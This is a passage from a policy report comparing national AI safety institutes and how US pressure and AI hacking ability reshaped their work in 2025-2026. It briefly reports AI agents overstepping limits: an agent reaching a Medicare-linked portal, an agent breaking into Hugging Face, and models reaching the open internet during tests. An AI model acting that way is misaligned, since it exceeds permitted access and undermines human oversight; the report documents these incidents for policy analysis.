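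Some evidence does show that Singapore's leaders take the harder risks seriously. The institute and its American and British counterparts led the Network's first joint test, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The third group of problems in the Singapore Consensus concerns control. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, has warned that autonomous agents could malfunction and weaken human oversight. However, hosting a conference on a danger commits an institute to much less than testing for it.

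A 2026 agreement between IMDA and Microsoft may matter more. The two will research agents and develop evaluation methods, and the safety institute will help them explore a framework for "trusted access to frontier AI models", according to TechNode Global. So far they have only agreed to explore the framework, but if it gives the institute access to models before their release, the institute could study dangers that a test of a finished chatbot would miss.

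The objection is therefore mostly right about the tests Singapore has carried out, but less so about where its work is heading. The modest choice was reasonable for a small country. Few other institutes were checking whether safeguards worked in Asian languages, and Britain already had a large team working on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. But this division of labour protects Singapore only if the larger institutes share what they find, and much of their most sensitive work is secret.

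On the scale used for the other bodies, Singapore's purpose, risks covered, powers, host and published work have held. Money and staff rate as mixed because the institute's duties have grown since 2022, but it still cites that year's grant to the Digital Trust Centre. The evidence for this rating is thin. Access to unreleased models is unclear.

### India: a safety institute inside a growth programme

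India's move toward a national institute began at the Seoul summit, where it took part in the ministerial statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, saw this as a sign of political interest in creating one. The Indian government announced an institute at the end of January 2025, the same week France opened INESIA.

The government presented the institute as part of the IndiaAI Mission, its programme for building up the country's AI industry. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the electronics and information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and his officials announced at the same event that more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI, would become available. Safety was one pillar of the programme, which focused mainly on computing power, data, skills and startups.

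The institute consists of a hub, which the mission "incubates", and partner institutions. According to the call for partners from IndiaAI, the body that runs the mission, each partner sets up its own "cell" and the hub gives the cells technical projects. The institute's official mandate is to advance Indian research on safe and trusted AI. It is also meant to train people and prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems.

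Like INESIA's, this arrangement makes the institute's money and staff hard to separate from its partners'. IndiaAI also expects each partner's tasks to be "dynamic", so the hub could move most of the cells from research on biased models to, say, protecting Indian models from hackers without changing the mandate.

#### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The change from "Safety" to "Impact" in the summits' names might suggest that India changed its aims for the occasion. A month before the summit, Lele and Pradhan (2026), of an Indian defence think tank, reviewed the earlier ones and wanted this one to produce results as well as debate.

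Official descriptions of the institute from before and after the summit are very similar. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that the institute was working to build "AI safety, security, and trust", and described the same model of a hub with partners. "Security" is more prominent here than in the original mandate, which referred to safe and trusted AI, but one word in a magazine is too little evidence of a new mission, especially as the magazine still listed safety first.

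The summit confirmed the institute's place in a larger system of AI governance. Telangana Today (2026), drawing on a government statement, linked India's AI Governance Guidelines to the event. The guidelines follow a "principle-based, techno-legal approach", or broad principles supported by technical tools. They name the safety institute alongside an AI Governance Group and an expert committee on technology and policy. This gives the institute bodies to advise regularly, but no power over companies.

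India's larger spending was on capacity. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, a page on a government-backed information site, lists 543 approved data and AI laboratories in smaller cities and 686 research and student fellowships. The mission already had these aims before the summit. The New Delhi summit seems to have given India a larger audience for its existing priorities, and the institute's purpose rates as held. Its published work is not rated because it is too hard to separate from its partners' work.

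### Australia: from abandoned guardrails to a new regulator

Australia put "safety" in its institute's name after the word had fallen out of favor. The government announced the institute in the last week of November 2025, about a week before the International Network dropped the word from its own name. In the transcript of the announcement, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said the decision fulfilled a commitment that Australia had made "in Australia's interest" in Seoul in May 2024.

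Despite its name, Australia's AI Safety Institute marked a step away from regulation. It replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails for AI, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* for the news agency AAP. The government decided to rely mainly on its existing laws instead. Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported a promise that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with those laws. On its official page, Australia's Department of Industry describes the more limited role of supporting the regulators who ensure compliance.

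#### Three goals and a small budget

The Australian institute is part of the industry department and has three goals: to test new models and applications, to help regulators respond to risks, and to shape safe AI and its international governance "in Australia's interests". The last phrase resembles part of the American centre's list of tasks, but the Australian institute has no duty to resist foreign regulation.

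The department also kept the promotion of AI separate, under its National AI Centre, which leads work with businesses on adopting AI and turns the safety institute's findings into practical advice for them. The safety institute's technical partners include CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, so security was part of the institute's work from the start.

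Its first leader, Kate Conroy, had been in charge of AI for the Royal Australian Air Force. The government gave the institute A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million for the first financial year. David Pocock, an independent senator, complained at a Senate hearing that this was far too little. Australia's average of about A$7.5 million a year is roughly a sixteenth of the A$120 million that AAP reports for the British institute. Ayres replied that the institute would grow stronger over time and that other parts of government also dealt with AI risks.

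Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, made an economic argument in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations in April 2026. She argued that Australia could lead a growing industry in AI safety for no more than A$100 million a year. Singapore had made the same argument earlier, but Chaney used it to ask for a bigger institute.

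#### What the institute began to study

The fullest official account of the institute's work is *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech by Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology. Charlton said the institute had started testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May and hired people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind.

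Charlton described two projects. In the first, the institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, study what happens when AI agents from many companies interact. He compared the problem to city traffic, where drivers can all obey the rules and still end up in a jam. A false instruction from one agent could spread through a network that no single company can see or control. In the second project, CSIRO leads research on how people can supervise and check very capable systems, with help from the institute and British partners.

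Despite its small budget, the Australian institute thus focuses more on loss of control than Singapore's does. Charlton called misalignment the most important frontier risk and described safety as the "enabler" of AI's benefits. An institute can evidently use the business case for safety to justify research on the hardest risks as well as tests of chatbots.

In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Kimberlee Weatherall (2026), a law professor at the University of Sydney, welcomed the warning but called for a more ambitious response. The government was still relying on existing regulators. In the same month it promised national standards for AI. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* presents these standards largely as a way to secure investment on Australian terms.

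#### An incident and a change of policy

Charlton told the forum that testers were discovering dangerous behaviour before it appeared in the real world. A month earlier an OpenAI agent had gained access to a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the company did not tell the government until September.

The government asked for a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, lists the safety institute, the signals directorate and the national cyber security coordinator among the bodies that carried out the review. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but kept the findings secret.

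Members of parliament were meanwhile holding their own inquiry. In October a committee with members from both main parties recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted companies to show security agencies new models early as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry and supported mandatory reporting of such incidents.

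On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new regulator. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of its models, maintain security throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. Companies that did not comply would face significant penalties. The government had decided that it needed binding rules a year after replacing the body that was to develop guardrails.

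The committee supported the regulator in its final report two weeks later. It made more than 40 recommendations, some on helping small businesses use AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. None of this had become law by early December.

The Australian institute's purpose and the risks it covers have not changed, although a year is a short time to judge a body that began work only in 2026. Its legal basis has not changed either, because the planned powers belong to the new regulator. Its access to unreleased models is unclear, since its agreements with frontier laboratories provide for cooperation only in general terms.

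If parliament passes the law, the institute is an obvious candidate to carry out the independent evaluations it requires, because it already tests frontier models. But on its present budget, it could examine very few of them thoroughly. The government would have to enlarge it or leave much of the work to private testers of the kind Singapore has spent several years encouraging.

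## Pressure from the United States on allies' AI rules and safety work

Many of the companies covered by the EU's duties on frontier models, Japan's draft bill and Australia's planned regulator are American, so the Trump administration had a commercial reason to care how its allies regulated AI. In 2025 American officials mostly urged allies to regulate less, with little success on AI itself. In 2026 they also began to decide which foreign testers could see the newest American models, which affected allies' safety work more directly than speeches or tariffs had.

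### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The EU laws he criticised by name dealt with online platforms and personal data.

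The American and British governments then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed, including most American allies, as did all eight other members of the International Network. A British spokesperson said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American objection was nearly the opposite, since Vance had complained of too much caution.

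Britain also provides the best evidence that the American position changed an ally's plans. Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The bill was expected to make companies hand over their largest models to UK AISI for testing. Ministers also had their own reason to wait, because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The delay left the institute dependent on the companies' voluntary cooperation, which became a problem in September 2026.

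The European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI liability directive at almost the same time as Vance's speech. The speech is very unlikely to have caused the decision, which was part of the Commission's annual work programme. Henna Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive, and denied giving in to American pressure.

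The White House turned Vance's themes into policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan said that too many international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It told American diplomats to promote innovation, American values and the other aims that NIST later set out for US CAISI in the International Network. By the end of 2026 several allies were seeking more international rules, through the Paris declaration on AI safety and Britain's plans for the G20.

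### What the trade texts say about AI

Trade threats were a stronger means of pressure, but American officials used them mainly on digital issues other than AI safety. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes or certain rules on online services and markets. He did not mention AI safety, and the agreements of that year contain little about it.

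| Text | On digital rules | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU–US joint statement, August 2025 | Both sides will address "unjustified digital trade barriers"; the EU will not charge online services for network use | The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips |
| US–Korea fact sheet, November 2025 | Laws on digital services, including platform rules, must not discriminate against American companies | AI is one of the fields for Korean investment |

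Neither text contains a request to change the EU's AI Act or the Korean AI Basic Act. The phrase "unjustified digital trade barriers" is vague enough that an American negotiator could later apply it to AI rules, but the EU did not accept that reading when it signed. The Korean act took effect on schedule about ten weeks after the fact sheet. Its fines were suspended, but strong complaints from Korean startups are enough to explain the suspension without American pressure.

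Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 over Canada's tax on large online companies, and the Canadian government dropped the tax two days later. The government had no AI law to give up, because its AI bill had lapsed two weeks before Trump took office. American policy still influenced what it did next. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said, also in June 2025, that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. A medium-sized country may hesitate to regulate alone even if nobody threatens it.

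#### The demand that did concern frontier AI

American officials made at least one direct request about frontier models. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code in July, and the AI Act duties it covers applied from August.

It is harder to judge whether US pressure contributed to the later delay to the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested in Brussels that the EU would have to loosen its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, called this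 "blackmail".

However, European companies and Mario Draghi had already asked for the delay. If American pressure had been decisive, legislators would probably also have eased the duties on frontier models, but they left those unchanged. American demands probably made the delay easier to propose, but European politicians had enough reasons of their own to want it.

Allies' rules for frontier AI were moving further from what Vance had wanted. The Commission then began to enforce the frontier duties against American companies. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies obey, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Japan and Australia were also preparing penalties that would apply to American developers.

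### Technology deals and joint testing

In September and October 2025 the White House signed non-binding technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea. In all three, the governments supported "pro-innovation" AI policy and sales of AI technology abroad. They also asked the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes to work with US CAISI on measuring AI and on standards.

This part of the agreements changed little. The institutes already worked together in the International Network, and measurement was the least controversial part of its work. J-AISI signed its memorandum with Anthropic the day after the American–Japanese agreement. Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office* describes the memorandum in similar terms, as work towards shared ways to assess AI's capabilities.

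Three months after the Korean agreement, the State Department organised the Korean institute's workshop on weapons risks. The workshop is a better sign of American influence because its subject suited American priorities, but the institute had worked on misuse from the start.

The United States can also use a partnership as a bargaining tool. In December 2025 the American government paused its technology agreement with Britain because of trade disputes, including over food standards and Britain's digital tax. The pause did not end all cooperation between UK AISI and US CAISI, because both remained members of the International Network.

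US CAISI itself became more political. Officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that also describes concerns about the centre's independence. An allied institute that shares a worrying test result with US CAISI must now assume that the president's advisers may see it early. They might act on it faster than a standards agency could, but they might also use it in a trade dispute.

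### June 2026: an export order that reached every ally

Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, became a diplomatic matter in the spring of 2026. On 12 May the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister that her government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic said it had extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Adnkronos' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that these included the Japanese government and several banks.

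Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check the nationality of everyone who used its models through shared cloud services, so it switched both off worldwide, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) explains. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and did not justify such a broad order.

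British officials asked for an exemption and were told there was "zero chance" of one. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, American officials thought they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for Britain alone. The European Commission also objected, with its spokesman Thomas Regnier saying such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

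The order affected safety testing less than the diplomatic alarm suggested. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models for risks before their release, so the order came too late to prevent those tests, although its wording would have covered any further work by British staff. Some organisations also kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the security company Dragos as one of them.

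Accounts conflict on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ever had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Next Web lists it among the bodies that lost access, but the same article says Anthropic had still been negotiating with it days earlier. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes an ENISA source who said that access was "not yet confirmed" and that the two sides had to agree on terms. ENISA therefore seems to have lost only an offer of access.

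The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after letting certain US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stronger safeguards, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called American policy volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

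*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was probably not aimed at allies. It says officials wanted to stop a dangerous model and used export controls because they had no better legal tool. Americans also lost access to the models in the worldwide shutdown, which supports this view. But officials restored access for American organisations first, and they refused to exempt Britain, even though it is a close ally with its own testers.

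### September 2026: American testers first

The dispute in September was over safety testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the model to UK AISI before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. Before that report, the decision had appeared to be Anthropic's own.

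*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons a senior official gave for the request. The government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request. Trump also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper.

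The security reason has some force, because if a new model can find unknown flaws, a government would want time to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But UK AISI was an experienced government tester that had examined earlier models without publicly known harm. Its testing was also most useful before a model's release. If American agencies take nearly all the time between a model's completion and its launch, British testers may get it only after customers do, when faults are harder to fix. A second team might also find a danger the first missed.

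A Cabinet Office spokesperson said UK AISI had tested OpenAI's most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in early September, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British access therefore depended on the model and the timing, and the institute kept some of its testing work.

The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, and the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the press reports of the request and the reversal. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, because the institute was already without it by 9 September. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British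 AI minister.

British ministers did not soften their public position in return. They announced their October defence measures the day after the news of the reversal, and Narayan prepared to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The dispute did not change the institute's mission, but it showed that another government could easily interrupt its most valuable work.

#### Other allies had less access to lose

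According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic agreed to provide it, but did not receive version 5.1. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra. ENISA protects computer networks and is separate from the AI Office, so its access to the models did not test the Office's powers.

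Most other safety bodies had no regular early access that the White House could interrupt. J-AISI's agreement with Anthropic did not provide for it, and the Korean institute was still seeking it in November. The Japanese government's access to Mythos was for cyber defence. For these institutes, the British case was mainly a warning that an agreement with an American company may not secure early access.

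Unlike Britain, the EU had a law it could use to seek access to models. Before the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, Regnier said the Commission would use them to get access to Mythos if necessary, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The AI Act's main duties depend on a model being placed on the European market. The Act is therefore much stronger than a voluntary arrangement once a company sells a model in Europe, but less helpful if the company offers it only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

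European politicians responded to the June order by calling for Europe to develop more of its own technology. French leaders wanted more support for Mistral, and the Commission cited the episode as a reason to pursue technological sovereignty. In the House of Lords, the British minister pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in sovereign AI. These plans could make allies less dependent on American decisions, but would not necessarily make them safer.

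### From fewer rules to a claim to go first

The American government's demands changed with its view of frontier AI. In May 2026, when the government extended testing agreements to more companies, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp move away from rapid innovation without guardrails. In June, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

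By July, Anthropic and OpenAI also needed White House approval for the partners they gave their most sensitive models to, according to a CNBC report summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Officials called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A system built to review American models at home thus let the government influence who could test them abroad. American officials cited security risks as a reason for allies to wait, a year and a half after Vance dismissed worries about safety in 2025.

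The earlier campaign against foreign regulation continued. US CAISI still has the task of opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome, and Trump still argued in the autumn that developers should largely police themselves. But his AI task force said on 9 October that companies must report security incidents involving their models. The United States restored British access two days later, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a softer attitude to international safety work. American officials will find it harder to object to incident reporting in Europe or Australia while they demand it at home.

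They could still object to who does the checking. Suppose the Commission ordered an evaluation of a new American model already on sale in Europe, and the White House told the model's developer to wait for further American tests. If the White House only made a request, the company would have to choose between a fine in Europe and trouble with its own government. If the White House used export controls, as in June, the company could face conflicting legal orders.

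## How AI's growing hacking ability changed priorities in 2026

AI safety bodies may have taken on more security work because AI became more dangerous in that field, and not only because of Washington's demands or the wish for economic growth. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was better at breaking into software than almost any human expert, and governments would have had to respond whoever was in the White House. If this is why the bodies turned to security, they were still doing their original job under new conditions.

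### What changed in the models

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models.

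Outside checks supported much of Anthropic's account of Mythos, though the company has a commercial reason to describe its product as uniquely powerful. The model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated as serious in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). Anthropic reported that by 22 May reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and found that about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. UK AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

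Fixes came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 75. More fixes were on the way, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. This was a problem for governments, because a hospital is safer only once someone has written the fix and the hospital has installed it.

In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which experts saw as an example of both hacking and loss of control. Soares describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

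### How governments reacted

Korea reacted within a week. On 14 April its science ministry announced emergency meetings, and the presidential National Security Office ordered ministries to respond, Digital Today reported. In Canada, Evan Solomon met Anthropic executives that month and told The Logic that the government had "robust safety measures". He cited the Canadian institute and the national cyber security centre, but said he had felt just as confident before the meeting.

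Members of the European Parliament were less confident. At a committee debate on 6 May, the Danish member Christel Schaldemose asked, "Are we capable of defending ourselves?", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Commission officials replied that the existing laws were adequate if properly applied. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, pointed to the powers the office would gain in August. In a letter that month, thirty members from six political groups also asked the Commission to get the cybersecurity agency ENISA access to Mythos.

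Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Henna Virkkunen answered with the AI Office's staff numbers and its coming powers. Neither shows whether the staff could test a model like Mythos. IAPP cites a Politico report that some of the Office's own officials considered it understaffed and too junior within the Commission to handle a major crisis.

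#### Project YATA-Shield

On 14 May Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called Japan's response a "race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*. Four days later the government adopted cyber defence measures for 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine (Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026)).

The package's name, Project YATA-Shield, stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror, because the government wanted to see the threat accurately. Official slides, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, set out what each group should do:

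- Senior managers of essential services should treat security as a necessary investment, install fixes quickly and prepare for incidents.
- Software companies should use advanced AI to find flaws before release, and deliver repairs early for products already in use.
- Banks and other financial firms should act first, so that other sectors can copy what works.
- J-AISI should provide technical support.

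Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity done faster. The larger change for J-AISI came in July, when the Government of Japan, in its second Basic Plan, told the institute to collect information on the cybersecurity performance of AI models and to evaluate that performance.

#### The EU's action plan

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026. It promised guidance by the end of the year on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The guidance would place no new duties on companies. The Commission also planned a secure platform for trying out such models in cyber defence, and a European capacity to evaluate models before release, due in 2027.

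*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) presents the Commission's plan as little more than recommendations and an attempt to negotiate access. That is fair for the short term, but the plan's evaluation capacity could matter more later. The Commission wants outside evaluators to supply that capacity, whereas CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the AI Office should be able to test models' hacking ability itself instead of relying on what developers declare.

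The main steps in France, Singapore and Australia are harder to connect with Mythos. President Macron's meeting on AI *sécurité* took place seven months after the disclosure. Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January, before Anthropic announced the model. Australia promised a regulator after an OpenAI agent reached a portal of the country's health insurance system.

### Who could use Mythos

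Several allied governments got access in early June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a larger programme. This access rarely went to a government's AI safety body.

| Government | Who had access | When |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI | By May 2026 |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Announced 2 June |
| Japan | Government and some banks, for cyber defence | Early June |
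| Korea | Internet security agency KISA and some large companies | Announced 3 June |
| EU | ENISA | Offered in June, testing by September |

Korea's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows that announced access did not always lead to practical use. In April the lawmaker Lee Haemin complained that Britain had access through its AI institute while Korea had none (Asia Business Daily's *Science Committee Calls for Strategic Response to 'Mythos Shock'*). The science ministry then considered a bid for access centred on the Korean institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). But Joyce Lee of Reuters reported that the access went to KISA. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reported that the American export order interrupted this access about ten days later, before the Korean organisations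 had put the model to practical use. The Korean institute got a smaller role in a separate agreement between Anthropic and the ministry, which covers testing how safe models are when used in Korean.

Giving a hacking model to the people who defend networks makes sense, but a cyber agency will use it to look for flaws in the country's software, not to find out whether the model deceives its developers. Governments outside Britain and the United States therefore gained a defensive tool, but their AI safety bodies got no chance to study the most worrying model of the year.

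Observers gave two reasons for Britain's advantage. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who contrasted UK AISI's "proven track record" with the AI Office, "an unknown quantity". Bertuzzi writes that leading companies prefer UK AISI because it cannot regulate them. Both reasons are plausible, but fear of regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI offered its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office in May.

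### The timing test

Only changes that governments made on or after 7 April 2026 could have been responses to the Mythos disclosure.

| Change | Date | Could Mythos or the July incident have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| INESIA placed under the defence secretariat | January 2025 | No |
| UK AISI renamed | February 2025 | No |
| Korean presidential group on AI security | March 2025 | No |
| US CAISI renamed | June 2025 | No |
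| Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | November 2025 | No |
| International Network renamed | December 2025 | No |
| Japan decides to enlarge J-AISI | December 2025 | No |
| AI Office calls for experts on frontier AI | February 2026 | No |
| Draft of J-AISI's new missions | 7 April 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| Project YATA-Shield | May 2026 | Yes, and the slides name Mythos |
| EU action plan | July 2026 | Very likely |
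| J-AISI told to evaluate models' cyber performance | July 2026 | Very likely |
| AI Office asks companies about escapes | November 2026 | Yes, the July incident |
| British defence measures | October 2026 | Probably in part |
| Australia announces a regulator | November 2026 | Perhaps, though an incident at home came first |

All the new names, INESIA's place in government and Japan's decision to enlarge its institute predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. The Japanese draft of J-AISI's missions, which include deterring threats to national security, is dated the same day as the announcement, so officials must have written it earlier.

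Supporters of the danger explanation can reply that Mythos was only the most visible point in a longer trend. Anthropic describes it that way, and UK AISI had measured steady growth in the length of the cyber tasks that models could finish alone, so a well-informed government could have anticipated this in 2025. The danger explanation fits Britain, whose ministers named cyberattacks among the reasons for their institute's new focus. It fits the American renaming poorly, because Howard Lutnick mainly complained about censorship and regulation. It does not fit the Digital Omnibus, because delaying rules on hiring software does not prevent hacking.

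The documents show more clearly than the dates whether AI's hacking ability prompted the later changes. Japan's slides give the restricted releases of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as their starting point, and the Commission's plan cites UK AISI's measurements. The dates alone are weak evidence because governments were busy with AI throughout 2026. The AI Office, for instance, would have gained its enforcement powers in August even without any incident.

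American pressure is a poor explanation for the cyber measures of 2026. In May the White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations, according to Schaefer, while European, Korean and Canadian politicians wanted access to it.

Concerns about competitiveness are harder to separate from concerns about danger. In the action plan, the European Commission argues that Europe needs its own frontier models, at a cost of "hundreds of billions of euro", partly because a foreign government could cut off access to models built elsewhere. But the Commission wanted such models before Mythos gave supporters of this industrial policy a better argument for it. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026) shows that in February the AI Office was recruiting experts to advise on Europe's "competitiveness, sovereignty and security" in frontier AI.

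### What the turn to cyber cost

Work on loss of control grew in 2026, as the AI Office's questions about escapes, Japan's proposed duties and the letter from UK AISI's directors show. The cyber incidents probably contributed to this growth, because it is easier to explain an abstract danger to a minister after an agent has broken out of a test.

Work on social harms mostly continued. Japan's July plan, written while Mythos was in the news, also calls for advice services for people harmed by AI, measures to protect young users, and studies of AI's effect on jobs. That month, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still listed impersonation and fraud among its subjects, along with systems that hinder human oversight.

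Bias became a lower priority mainly in 2025, when British ministers dropped it from their AI institute's work and the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI. The cyber emergency came later, so it cannot have caused either decision, although it may have made them harder to reverse.

New funding and hiring are more clearly focused on cybersecurity. The Commission's planned evaluation capacity "must include cybersecurity", while biotechnology and other areas are listed only as further uses. The AI Office's safety unit has so many cybersecurity specialists that it is better prepared to check how a company secures its models than whether a model treats people fairly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that cyber risks were a sensible place to start enforcement, but that regulators should not ignore biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible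 "warning shot".

#### Is security work safety work?

Much of this cybersecurity work is safety work. The Bletchley Declaration listed cybersecurity among AI's dangers, so a safety body that ignored Mythos would have neglected its job. Precautions against hacking also protect against other dangers. Strong containment, for example, can stop an agent that escapes by accident as well as one that a criminal directs. Tests of hacking ability can also point to broader progress, since Sioli told members of parliament that Mythos's leap in cyber ability was linked to large gains in its other abilities (IAPP).

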